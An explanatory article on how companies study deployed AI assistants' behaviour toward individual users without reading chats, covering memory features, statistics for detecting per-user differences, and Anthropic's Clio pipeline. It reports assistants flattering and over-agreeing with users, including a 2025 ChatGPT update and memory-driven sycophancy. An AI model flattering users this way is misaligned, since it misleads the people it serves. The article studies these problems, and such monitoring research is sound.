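# Privacy-Preserving Aggregate Analysis of How Deployed AI Assistants Behave with Individual Users

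## Assistants that differ between users, and how they are studied without reading chats

Privacy-preserving aggregate analysis is a way to study how people use a deployed AI assistant, and how it answers them, without anyone reading the conversations. Software, usually a second language model, labels or summarises each conversation, and researchers work from totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, does this with a tool called Clio. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used automated labels to study emotional use of its product. These tools work well for showing what people generally do with an assistant. It is harder to find out whether an assistant behaves differently towards different people, and doing so may require information about individuals that the tools are designed to withhold.

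Suppose two people upload the same bakery business plan to an AI assistant and ask for feedback. The plan assumes the shop will be full of customers from the first month. One answer opens by calling this assumption the plan's main weakness. The other praises the plan warmly, suggests some ideas for the menu and mentions near the end that early sales can vary. Some of this difference may be chance, since a language model picks its words partly at random, but there are also systematic reasons for it.

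### The current conversation and the user's settings

A model bases each answer on all the text it is given, including everything earlier in the same chat. A user who has just mentioned resigning from a job to open a bakery therefore gives the model a different input from a user who hasn't, even if their requests are word for word the same. Small cues can change the answer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which models often dropped a correct factual answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" and agreed more readily with a claim when the user stated it as a personal belief. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user is usually called sycophancy.

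Other differences come from settings. Custom instructions are standing guidance that the user writes once. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) says they tell ChatGPT what to know about the user and how the user wants it to respond. Claude's equivalent, called "Instructions for Claude" in Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, applies to the whole account. ChatGPT users can also adjust its warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*) or choose a personality such as Friendly, Candid or Efficient.

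According to an OpenAI help page, a personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates, but the page's sample answers suggest that it can also affect what ChatGPT says. When a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that someone read an hour ago, the Candid answer is "Probably, yeah", while the Efficient answer is that nothing follows without more data. OpenAI also recommends Candid for gut checks on plans and promises that it will point out risks and gaps. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, but a user's choice of style could plausibly affect how prominently ChatGPT mentions the bakery's weak assumption.

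### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Memory carries information from earlier chats into new ones, and it can do this without the user writing any instructions. By 2026, all three of these assistants had it.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT may use to answer a user. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when relevant context seems likely to help. The current version of memory keeps updating a broad summary of the user, while the older version kept an explicit list of items. A panel below an answer can show which sources contributed to it, although OpenAI warns that the panel may leave out some factors.

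Claude's memory changed in August 2026. The older system, which Enterprise customers still have, summarised a user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that the new one saves separate topics during the chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take that into account in the next conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise plans. Claude stores nothing about health, religion, politics and similar matters unless the user asks it to, and each project has a separate memory.

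Google's Gemini builds a profile from past chats unless the user turns off the setting that saves them. 9to5Google reported in March 2026 that this memory had become widely available. Google had also opened a second feature, Personal Intelligence, to free accounts; users who opt in let Gemini draw on other Google services such as Gmail and YouTube. According to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*, for example, Gemini will not recommend milk-based products to someone who has told it about a lactose intolerance. WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) says that a page where users can read and correct what Gemini has stored launched in November.

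All three assistants let a user hold a chat without personalisation. Gemini can also regenerate a personalised answer without it, according to a Google help page, which is close to the comparison a researcher would want. Without such a comparison, it is easy to miss why the answers differ. The two bakery conversations might look identical until the answers diverge, because the difference comes from chats held months earlier.

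Jain and colleagues tested whether memory makes assistants more agreeable. They had 38 US college students use a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models requests for personal advice, both without context and with a student's conversations, or a memory profile drawn from them, added to the input. Another model judged whether each answer found any fault with the person asking. With memory profiles, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable when the added conversations were synthetic and belonged to no user, so part of the effect may come from the length of the context alone.

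These numbers also may not reflect differences between users, because they compare answers with and without memory, and memory might make an assistant more agreeable to everyone by the same amount. The study's other test comes closer to measuring such differences. Students rated how well explanations of political topics reflected their own views. When a model had inferred those views correctly, its explanations mirrored them more, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Students with opposite politics would then receive explanations that lean in opposite directions. The effect is modest and the sample small, but a general rise in agreeableness would not produce this pattern.

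An assistant's past replies can also affect how it treats a user later. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) simulated users with mistaken beliefs, who talked to an assistant that either supported them or pushed back. With the memory system Zep, answers to later moral questions were sycophantic 24.8% of the time after a supportive assistant and 15.7% after a critical one. Rates dropped sharply across all the memory systems tested when the simulated user admitted the error. So an assistant may come to treat two people with the same mistaken belief differently because their earlier conversations went differently. Simulations cannot show how common this is among real users. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

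### Per-user divergence and its look-alikes

Per-user divergence means differences in how the same assistant responds to different users making comparable requests. These differences can be beneficial, as they are for the person who cannot digest milk. *PersistBench* (2026) offers a way to identify the bad cases. It considers requests that call for a neutral, factual answer independent of the user's beliefs, and counts a failure when remembered beliefs or traits inappropriately bias the answer towards the user. By this standard, the tone of the comments on the bakery plan may vary between users, but the judgement of its sales forecast should not. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that memory makes such failures harder to notice because a belief can influence a later answer without the user restating it.

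An assistant that responds to everyone in the same way can also seem different to two users if their request mix, meaning the kinds of task they bring, differs. For example, an assistant might challenge 30% of business plans and 2% of recipe questions, whoever asks. A user with 90 business plans and 10 recipe questions would then be challenged in about 27 of 100 conversations, and a user with 10 business plans and 90 recipe questions in about 5. The first user may well describe the assistant as critical and the second as easygoing.

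Much therefore depends on how "comparable" is defined, and no definition suits every purpose. Users rarely send identical requests, so a researcher who insists on identical wording will find almost nothing to compare. But a category as wide as "business advice" will group a first-time baker's rough plan with an accountant's forecast, and differences in request mix will again affect the comparison.

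Some changes reach every user at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. ChatGPT would probably have praised the bakery plan more on the 26th than on the 20th, whoever sent it. A researcher who compared one user's chat from the 20th with another's from the 26th could easily mistake the update's effect for a difference in how the model treats the two users. A/B tests, in which a company temporarily assigns different models to different users, cause similar confusion. An analyst therefore needs the date and model version of each conversation before looking for differences between users.

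### Why companies study real use

The April update also shows why tests before release are not enough. OpenAI had run its standard test sets, asked experts to try the model and given it to a small number of users. The test results looked good and the users seemed to like the model. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy specifically. Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The problem became clear over two days of monitoring early use and feedback. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio*, tests before release can only cover the issues that someone thought to look for.

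To find problems in data from real use, researchers have to ask the right question or use a method that can find patterns nobody asked about. OpenAI's small trial was real use, but the company missed the fault because it was looking at ratings, preferences and usage patterns. Clio is meant to find patterns nobody asked about by grouping conversations from the bottom up.

The case for real data is even stronger when studying differences between users. Testers often begin with an empty account, and Jain and colleagues note that evaluations of sycophancy are often limited to prompts without any user context. Interactions in WildChat, a widely used public collection of real conversations, average only 2.5 turns per user. Testers can invent a few histories for an assistant to remember, but they can hardly invent the range that users of a popular assistant have built up over months.

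Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons not to have employees read users' chats. Users share sensitive personal and business information, the reading is repetitive, and some of the material may distress reviewers. Users also send millions of messages a day, far more than any human team could read. This last reason is the weakest, because a small random sample can still be useful. But the chats in a small sample are just as sensitive, and studying memory makes the privacy problem worse. A reader who wanted to know why one baker got only praise might have to go through that person's older chats about money, family or health.

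### Three meanings of "privacy-preserving"

Companies and researchers use the phrase "privacy-preserving" for at least three different things, and a system can meet one standard while failing another.

Studying chats without reading them can mean that no person reads them. In OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, classifiers, which are programs that attach fixed labels, processed nearly 40 million interactions and returned only the labels. This method does not limit what the labels reveal. A program could mark a single account as emotionally dependent without anyone having read a word, and the account's owner might object to the label as much as to a human reader.

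The phrase can also mean that only group results come out. Clio, for instance, discards groups that fall below a minimum number of accounts and conversations (an aggregation threshold), so that a rare topic does not point to one person. A company could meet this standard while its staff read every chat, if it published only totals. The same tool can also meet the standard in research but not in enforcement. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) says that analysts see only the groups, while the trust and safety team, which enforces the rules of use, can trace a suspicious group to individual accounts.

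In the strictest sense, preserving privacy means providing a mathematical guarantee. The best known is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's or one record's data can change the probability of any published result. This protects users from people who see the result, but not from whoever does the analysis. An employee could read all the chats, count those about bakeries, and publish the count with suitable random noise added, and the guarantee would still hold. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are difficult to apply to Clio because it produces rich written descriptions. They rely instead on several layers of filtering and on tests of how much private information gets through.

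All three meanings involve a choice about whether the software links a user's conversations. Conversation-level analysis treats each conversation separately. It would place both bakery chats in a group about business plans and record how often the assistant challenged the plan. A figure of 50% could mean that the assistant challenges every user half of the time, or that it always challenges half of the users and never challenges the rest. Account-level analysis can distinguish these cases because it links the labels of each account's conversations, even if the company reports only group results.

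OpenAI's study of emotional use shows why it helps to connect labels from the same account. Among heavy users of voice mode, emotionally expressive conversations made up a large share of use for only a small group, and the company said that averages over the whole platform may hide such a group. The drawback is that the software must hold a record of what one account has been doing over time, at least while the analysis runs, and that record is more revealing than any single label. Connecting the labels also does not account for differences in what users ask for. An account with many challenges from the assistant may belong to someone it treats severely, or to someone who sends it many business plans.

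## Why an average cannot show how users differ

An assistant that treats all users alike can have the same average as one that singles out a few. A made-up example shows what a researcher would need to tell the two apart.

### Two worlds with the same average

In world A, the assistant flatters every user in 10% of their conversations. In world B, it flatters 90% of users in 5% of their conversations and the other 10% of users in 55% of theirs. The average in world B is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%, which is also 10%. If a researcher draws one conversation from each user, about 10% of the sample will contain flattery in either world, and a larger sample will only make that estimate more precise.

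A second conversation from each user helps tell the two worlds apart, provided the researcher knows which conversations came from the same user. In world A, the chance that both contain flattery is 10% × 10%, or 1%. In world B, it is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%. Among 100,000 users, about 1,000 would be flattered twice in world A and 3,250 in world B. Without the link between conversations, the researcher has 200,000 chats, of which 10% contain flattery in either world.

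The share of users flattered twice equals the average of the squared user rates. Subtracting the square of the average rate gives the variance, which measures how much the rates differ between users. In world B the variance is 0.0325 − 0.01 = 0.0225, so the standard deviation is 15 percentage points. In world A both are zero.

Two conversations per user still don't reveal the shape of the distribution. In world C, the assistant flatters 4 in every 13 users in 32.5% of their conversations and never flatters the rest. The average is again 10%, and the share of users flattered in both conversations is again 3.25%. The data from worlds B and C differ only once there is a third conversation, when the assistant flatters 1.7% of users in all three in B and 1.1% in C. Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan (2025) give the general rule in *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data*. With t observations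 per user, a researcher can learn only the first t moments of the distribution (the average rate, the average squared rate, the average cubed rate and so on). Populations with the same first t moments produce the same data, however many users there are.

In practice, averages do hide tails like the one in world B. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) reanalysed three experiments in which researchers had sent fictitious job applications, typically four per job, with names that signalled race or sex. It treated each job as a very small experiment to estimate how much employers differed. In the two more recent experiments, most firms barely discriminated and a few did so heavily. Across all three, the standard deviation of the gap in callback rates was roughly twice the average gap. But the researchers who ran the experiments wrote the applications and assigned the names at random,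 whereas users of an assistant write their own requests.

### Differences in what users ask

Suppose the assistant agrees with the user in 60% of advice chats and 20% of coding chats, regardless of who asks. A user whose chats are 80% advice and 20% coding sees agreement in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% of them. A user with the reverse mix sees it in 28%. If half of all users had each mix, the calculation from world B would give a standard deviation of 12 points, even with no per-user divergence.

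Request mix can also hide a real difference. At the rates above, a user with equal numbers of advice and coding chats sees 40% agreement. Another user's chats might be 20% advice and 80% coding, with the assistant agreeing in 80% of the advice chats and 30% of the coding chats. This user's total is also 40%, although the assistant agrees with them more often in both kinds of chat.

One remedy is to compare advice chats only with other advice chats, but this leaves little data per user. Someone who mostly codes may have only one advice chat out of five, and a single observation per user gives no information about spread. Another remedy is to predict each user's agreement rate from their mix of requests and study how far the actual rate is from the prediction. This uses every conversation, but the categories must still be narrow enough that the requests within each one are comparable.

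### Differences produced by chance

Users can also look different by chance. If every user's true rate of flattery is 10% and the researcher has five conversations from each, about 8% of users will still show a rate of 40% or more. On a service with a million users, about 81,000 people would seem to receive at least four times the normal amount of flattery, even though the assistant treats them like everyone else.

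With five conversations from each of 10,000 accounts, the expected numbers in worlds A and B are as follows:

| Flattered conversations out of five | Accounts in world A | Accounts in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,905 | 6,982 |
| 1 | 3,280 | 1,945 |
| 2 | 729 | 469 |
| 3 | 81 | 347 |
| 4 | 5 | 206 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 |

The share of accounts at 40% or more is 8.1% in world A and 10.7% in world B, so the two would look much alike if a company reported only this figure. At 60% or more, the shares are 0.9% and 6.0%. Plots of raw user rates, such as those in OpenAI's study of emotional use, need the same caution, especially for accounts with few conversations.

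### Recovering the spread from a few conversations

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, show how to correct for chance. They use the example of a large set of coins, each flipped twice. If about a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and the rest land once on each side, then nearly all of the coins must be fair, because biased coins would produce more matching pairs. A coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably fair, even though its observed rate of heads is 100%.

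With more observations, the method counts pairs, triples and larger sets within each user's record. An account with three flattered conversations out of five has three flattered pairs out of a possible ten, and one flattered triple out of ten. The share of flattered pairs, averaged over all accounts, is an unbiased estimate of the average squared rate. In the table, this estimate is 1% for world A and 3.25% for world B, which matches the true values. The raw rates would give a standard deviation of 13 points in world A, where the true value is zero, and 19 points in world B, where it is 15. Triples and larger sets give estimates of the higher moments, and a computer then searches for the histogram of user rates that best fits all of these estimates.

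Tian and colleagues measure the error as the average distance users' rates would have to move to turn the estimated histogram into the true one. For raw rates, this error is of order 1/√t, however many users there are. Their method's error is at most π/t plus a term that grows with 3^t and shrinks with the square root of the number of users. They prove that no method can have a worst-case average error below 1/(4t).

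These guarantees are weak for short records, and at five conversations the theorem guarantees nothing. At that length π/t is about 0.63, and the additional term is nearly 5 for a million users and 95% confidence. A researcher who ignored the data and guessed 50% for every user could never be off by more than 0.5.

The method seems to do much better in practice than in the worst case. Tian and colleagues tested it on 25,156 airline flights, each with at least 50 records of whether it left late, so they could check the result against a close estimate of the true distribution of delay rates. Six or ten records per flight were enough to recover that distribution closely. The method can also find no difference. Using Norwegian records of dog litters, they found no detectable variation between litters in the chance that a puppy is male.

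Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, improved on this by choosing the histogram that makes the observed counts most probable. They quote the earlier method's additional term with 2^t instead of 3^t, but it still grows exponentially. Their estimator's error is of order 1/t when t is small compared with the logarithm of the number of users, N, and of order 1/√(t log N) over a wide range of larger t. No estimator can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. Since the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14, a researcher with a handful of conversations per user will soon gain little by adding users. A longer record of each person would help more, but it would also be more intrusive.

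The estimation requires only the table of counts, not account identities. A company could link conversations just long enough to count them, then keep only six totals. For a formal privacy guarantee, it would also have to add noise to the totals before publishing them.

Finding out whether users differ at all is easier. Kania and colleagues show that two observations per user are enough, and that the smallest detectable spread shrinks in proportion to 1/(t^½ n^¼), where t is the number of observations (here, conversations) per user and n is the number of users. For a million users with two conversations each, the smallest detectable spread is roughly two percentage points, give or take a constant factor. Halving it takes four times as many conversations per user or sixteen times as many users.

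The shape of the distribution is harder to estimate. Kania and colleagues took US counties' votes in eight presidential elections and fitted both the moment method and maximum likelihood to half of the counties. The two estimates matched on eight moments, but maximum likelihood produced three clusters (always Democratic, always Republican and swing counties), while the moment method produced a more gradual range. When they were tested on the other half of the counties, most of the tests rejected the moment method's estimate and none rejected the clusters. A company that claims to have found a distinct group of heavily flattered users should run a similar check on accounts it left out of the fit.

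All of these methods assume that a user's rate is stable and that conversations are independent. Someone who brings back the same business plan five times in one evening provides closer to one observation than five, and the matching answers will look like a difference between users. Unequal numbers of conversations per user also cause problems. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) notes that the model adapts easily to them, but cautions about what the data can then identify. The number of conversations may also depend on how the assistant treats the user. If the heavily flattered users in world B had three times as many conversations as everyone else, 17.5% of all conversations would contain flattery, though the average rate across users would still be 10%.

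Comparing averages before and after an update can also hide differences between users. Average flattery can stay level even if the assistant has become more flattering to half of its users and less flattering to the other half. *Optimal Estimation of Change in a Population of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and Kakade, 2019) shows that estimating the distribution of individual changes is, in the worst case, as hard as estimating the joint distribution of old and new rates.

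Even a good estimate of the spread may leave it unclear who is in the tail, the small share of users whose conversations differ most from the typical user's. In world B, a user with two flattered conversations out of five has a 59% chance of belonging to the heavily flattered group, and a user with three has a 97% chance. In world A, the same records are no evidence that one user differs from another. A researcher has to estimate which world it is, and the uncertainty in that estimate also affects claims about individual users. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, estimated a probability of at least 74% that an employer who called back one woman and no men was discriminating against men. Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable uncertainty*, found that this lower bound fell to 2% once they allowed for sampling error. For employers who called back four women and no men,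 it fell only from 97% to 88%.

### Labelling errors that follow the user

The examples so far have assumed that the software recognises flattery correctly. If it makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone, those mistakes narrow the gap between users but cannot create a gap where none exists. For example, a classifier that catches 85% of flattery and wrongly flags 5% of other conversations would turn world B's true rates of 5% and 55% into 9% and 49%.

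Classifier errors that recur for the same user can make users appear to differ when they don't. In world A, the assistant flatters everyone in 10% of conversations. If the classifier misses half of the flattery for 90% of users and makes no other mistakes with them, their measured rate is 5%. If something about the writing or topics of the other 10% makes it catch all of the flattery but wrongly flag half of everything else, their measured rate is 10% + 45% = 55%. World A then looks exactly like world B, and adding more users or conversations won't reveal the mistake. The correction for chance doesn't help either, because these errors are systematic.

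Real classifiers make this kind of error. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about résumés, security-related programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Someone who prepares a Dungeons & Dragons game every week could therefore be wrongly flagged every week.

A user's language can have the same effect. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), language models judged whether other models had complied with requests for misinformation or refused. They typically agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time, but agreement was notably lower and more variable for Igbo, a problem that would affect every chat an Igbo speaker has in that language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports an even larger gap among early detectors of AI-written text, which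 wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native writers, against 5% of essays by US eighth-graders. *Style as a Confound* (2026) cautions that topic and personal style may explain part of such gaps. The explanation hardly matters for a study of divergence, since any lasting trait that makes errors more likely can have this effect.

High overall accuracy is therefore not enough. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives a stricter condition for a regression on model-made labels, which is that the errors must average zero for every combination of the variables under study. Otherwise the result is biased and may change with the choice of labelling model. Repeating the analysis with a second model is an easy check, though both models may make the same errors. A better check is to compare labels with human judgements separately for different languages, topics and styles. That requires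 someone to read conversations, and conversations from volunteers or public collections may include few people from the tail.

### What a minimum group size removes

The tail may consist of exactly the small groups that an aggregation threshold leaves out. Suppose an assistant keeps encouraging the mistaken beliefs of 300 users, spread evenly over 60 unusual topics. If the software groups conversations by topic and requires at least 20 accounts per group, it will discard all 60 groups because each has only five. If it instead puts these users into a broad group of 30,000 accounts, the group will meet the threshold, but they will be only 1% of the accounts in its average.

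Whether a group meets the minimum number of accounts depends largely on how the software forms the groups. A group defined by the assistant's behaviour, such as "encourages a mistaken belief", could bring the 300 together and easily meet the minimum. On a service with 100 million users, even 0.1% is 100,000 people. But a single account with a thousand alarming conversations will never meet the minimum, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is of no use for finding rare patterns.

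Official statistics have the same difficulty. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (2022) warns that suppression can completely hide rare diagnoses. *SafeTab-P* (2025), on a method for detailed US census tables, explains that dropping small counts after adding random noise also makes the published counts too high on average, most of all for the smallest groups. A group near the cut-off is more likely to appear if the noise raised its count. A random sample of conversations should produce a similar bias, because chance partly determines which small groups reach the minimum.

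Broader categories can keep some of the users at the extreme in the published data. With a minimum of 100 accounts per row, world B's table would lose its last row, which counts the 50 people whom the assistant flattered every time. If the company merged the last three rows into "three or more", the published total of about 600 would include those 50.

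## How Clio turns conversations into described groups

Clio forms its groups with language models and a standard clustering algorithm. Tamkin and colleagues published most of the details, including the prompts. They also ran the tool on WildChat, so readers can follow a real chat from start to finish. In one example, a user wants a social media caption for a short video called "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing?"

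### From a chat to a summary

A Clio run begins with a sample of conversations. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues gave every conversation the same chance of being picked. For others, they picked Claude's replies at random and included each conversation up to the chosen reply. The second method favours long chats, since a chat with ten replies is about ten times as likely to enter the sample as a chat with one. With either method, someone who starts several chats a day contributes many more conversations than someone who starts two a month.

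Analysts can also narrow the sample with a screening question. Before the 2024 US election, for instance, Anthropic had a model decide whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, then ran Clio on those that did.

A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) then answers a set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. Some facets have a fixed set of possible answers, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is, and ordinary code can compute others, such as the number of turns. The clusters come from the answers to open questions, such as what the user's overall request is. The model is prompted to answer these in at most two English sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. For the caption request, it wrote that the user wanted a caption for a reel about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.

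This summary is slightly wrong, because the video was about video marketing. The error hardly affects a count of topics, but every later stage uses the summary rather than the chat. Summaries can also lose tone. Another WildChat user, who wanted advice about a Roblox game, told the assistant not to give generic answers and spelled "skill improvement" in mocking alternating capitals. The summary includes the request for something beyond generic skill improvement but omits the mockery.

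The summary also omits the assistant's reply, because the question was only about the request. The two bakery owners who uploaded the same business plan would both get a summary such as "wants feedback on a business plan for a bakery", although one received criticism and the other praise. To see that difference, a researcher would have to add a facet about the reply.

### From summaries to clusters

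Next, a separate model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so requests for captions lie close together as points in 768-dimensional space.

An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into k clusters, a number the analyst chooses. It starts with k centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing. Each repetition reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres. Different starting centres can lead to different clusters. The algorithm also assigns each conversation to exactly one cluster, even if it fits none very well.

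For large samples, k can be in the thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they could help people work out how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means works well even though types of conversation shade into one another, which makes the boundaries between clusters partly arbitrary. The caption request joined the cluster "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", but with another value of k it could plausibly have joined one about marketing for small businesses.

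The choice of facet matters more than the choice of k. Clio clusters the answers to one open question at a time, so the same chats form different clusters if the question changes, for example to one about the user's prompting style. Clio could gather the 300 users with mistaken beliefs from the earlier example into one group only if the question were about the assistant's conduct.

### Names, hierarchy and display

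A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, writes a name and a two-sentence description for each cluster. Its input is 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it, which help it describe what sets the cluster apart. In a big cluster, 50 summaries are a small sample. If 1% of the conversations have some unusual feature, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including even one of them, and a single example may still not influence the description.

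Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and divides the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, so that each neighbourhood fits into the model's input. The model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood and removes near-duplicates. It then assigns every cluster to the best-fitting category and renames each category based on the clusters it now contains. Clio repeats this process for each level of the hierarchy.

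The number of clusters shrinks by about the same factor from each level to the one above it. With L levels, each level has about (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)) times as many clusters as the one below it, where n_base and n_top are the numbers of clusters at the bottom and top levels. With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 1/10, so the middle level has 100 clusters.

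The cluster that contains the caption request belongs to "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms", which belongs to "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs". These categories suit the request because its video is for small businesses. But the lowest cluster covers captions on all sorts of topics, so any captions for holiday photos in it would also count as business marketing at the top level.

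Analysts see the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the clusters by another facet, such as the share of refusals or of conversations in Spanish, and follow changes over time. They can open example chats only if the data are public or synthetic, unless they are among the few employees with special permission.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, including $45 for extracting facets. That is about half a dollar per thousand conversations, so cost is hardly the obstacle to analysing several conversations from each user.

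### Four layers of privacy protection

Clio protects privacy at four points. The prompt for each open facet tells the model to leave out identifying details. Clio then discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. The prompt for cluster names and descriptions repeats the instruction to leave out private information. Finally, a model called the privacy auditor (Claude 3.5 Sonnet again) rates every name and description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that contain private information.

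| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | A named person who has launched a new cheese |
| 2 | A particular company, school or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An invitation to visit a relative in Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
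| 5 | Nobody | An analogy for lists and sets in the programming language Python |

Scores of 3 and above are acceptable. The scale measures how identifiable people are, not how sensitive the subject is. In one example in the auditor's prompt, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores a 5 because it could apply to many people.

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues used the auditor to score text at three stages. About 10% of raw conversations and about 1.5% of summaries scored 1 or 2, which counts as containing private information. None of the cluster descriptions scored that low, with nearly all scoring 5 and a few scoring 4.

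Much of the privacy protection comes from the steps after the summary. If 1.5% of summaries contain private information, a random set of 50 has about a 53% chance of including at least one such summary. Roughly half of the descriptions would therefore come from input with some private information, yet the auditor found none in the output.

The result of "none" is less certain than it sounds because it may rest on few descriptions. The sample was 5,000 conversations according to the main text, but 25,000 according to a table in the appendix. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assumed when estimating the cost, there would have been only 50 or 250 descriptions. With no leaks found, the true rate could still be up to about 6% for 50 descriptions or about 1% for 250, at 95% confidence.

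The test also relied on the same auditor that serves as the final layer, so if the auditor misses some type of leak, the leak will get through and the test will not count it. Tamkin and colleagues did check the auditor on 1,237 examples, and it classified 98% of them correctly. In 630 of these, people and models had inserted made-up private details into real cluster descriptions. This is good evidence that the auditor detects the kinds of detail in those examples. It is weaker evidence that the auditor detects leaks someone causes on purpose, which Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to produce in *CLIOPATRA*.

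### How well Clio recovered topics in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the whole process on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and then full chats in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered these chats without being given the categories. It then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories, and 94% of the chats ended up in the right one, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

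Accuracy was 84% on another 19,488 chats about 18 harmful or unethical subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the errors partly to Claude's tendency to avoid engaging with such material, which affected both the invented chats and the analysis. Some categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped.

The top-level categories that Clio generated itself were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into one that also covered fixing technology problems. Chats a model writes to fit a category are also probably easier to sort than real ones, which may change subject halfway through.

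Staff also checked real conversations by hand, comparing 200 chats with their summaries. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate overall, including 93% for the 100 random chats and 98% for the 100 that had triggered a safety classifier. Most errors occurred in long chats about several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

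Errors of this size matter little for broad questions about topics. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) estimated how much people use Claude for different occupations in two ways, by classifying individual conversations and by classifying whole clusters. The two methods gave similar results when the clusters were fairly large.

All the accuracy figures from 2024 are for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic planned to move Clio to newer models as they became available, so the error rates in 2026 are probably different.

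### How outside researchers used Clio in 2026

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) described a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies with Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford studied how people work with Claude, and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how they feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. Anthropic ran the tool for the groups, which never saw any conversations from Claude's users.

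Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how each research group proposed its questions and facets, which Anthropic's staff helped put in a form the tool could handle. Anthropic then tried the facets on WildChat, where the researchers could compare the answers with the chats and make final changes. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the full studies on conversations from April and May 2026.

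Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai. METR received results from about 250,000 conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. All three samples excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. The Claude Code sample included only people who had allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models. It covered the weeks around a model release so METR could compare usage before and after.

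Before sharing the results, Anthropic's staff read the name and description of every cluster. They redacted or removed 1.9% of clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. These clusters contained between 3% and 4.3% of each study's conversations. Anthropic shared most of the evidence of misuse but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a reason for each change.

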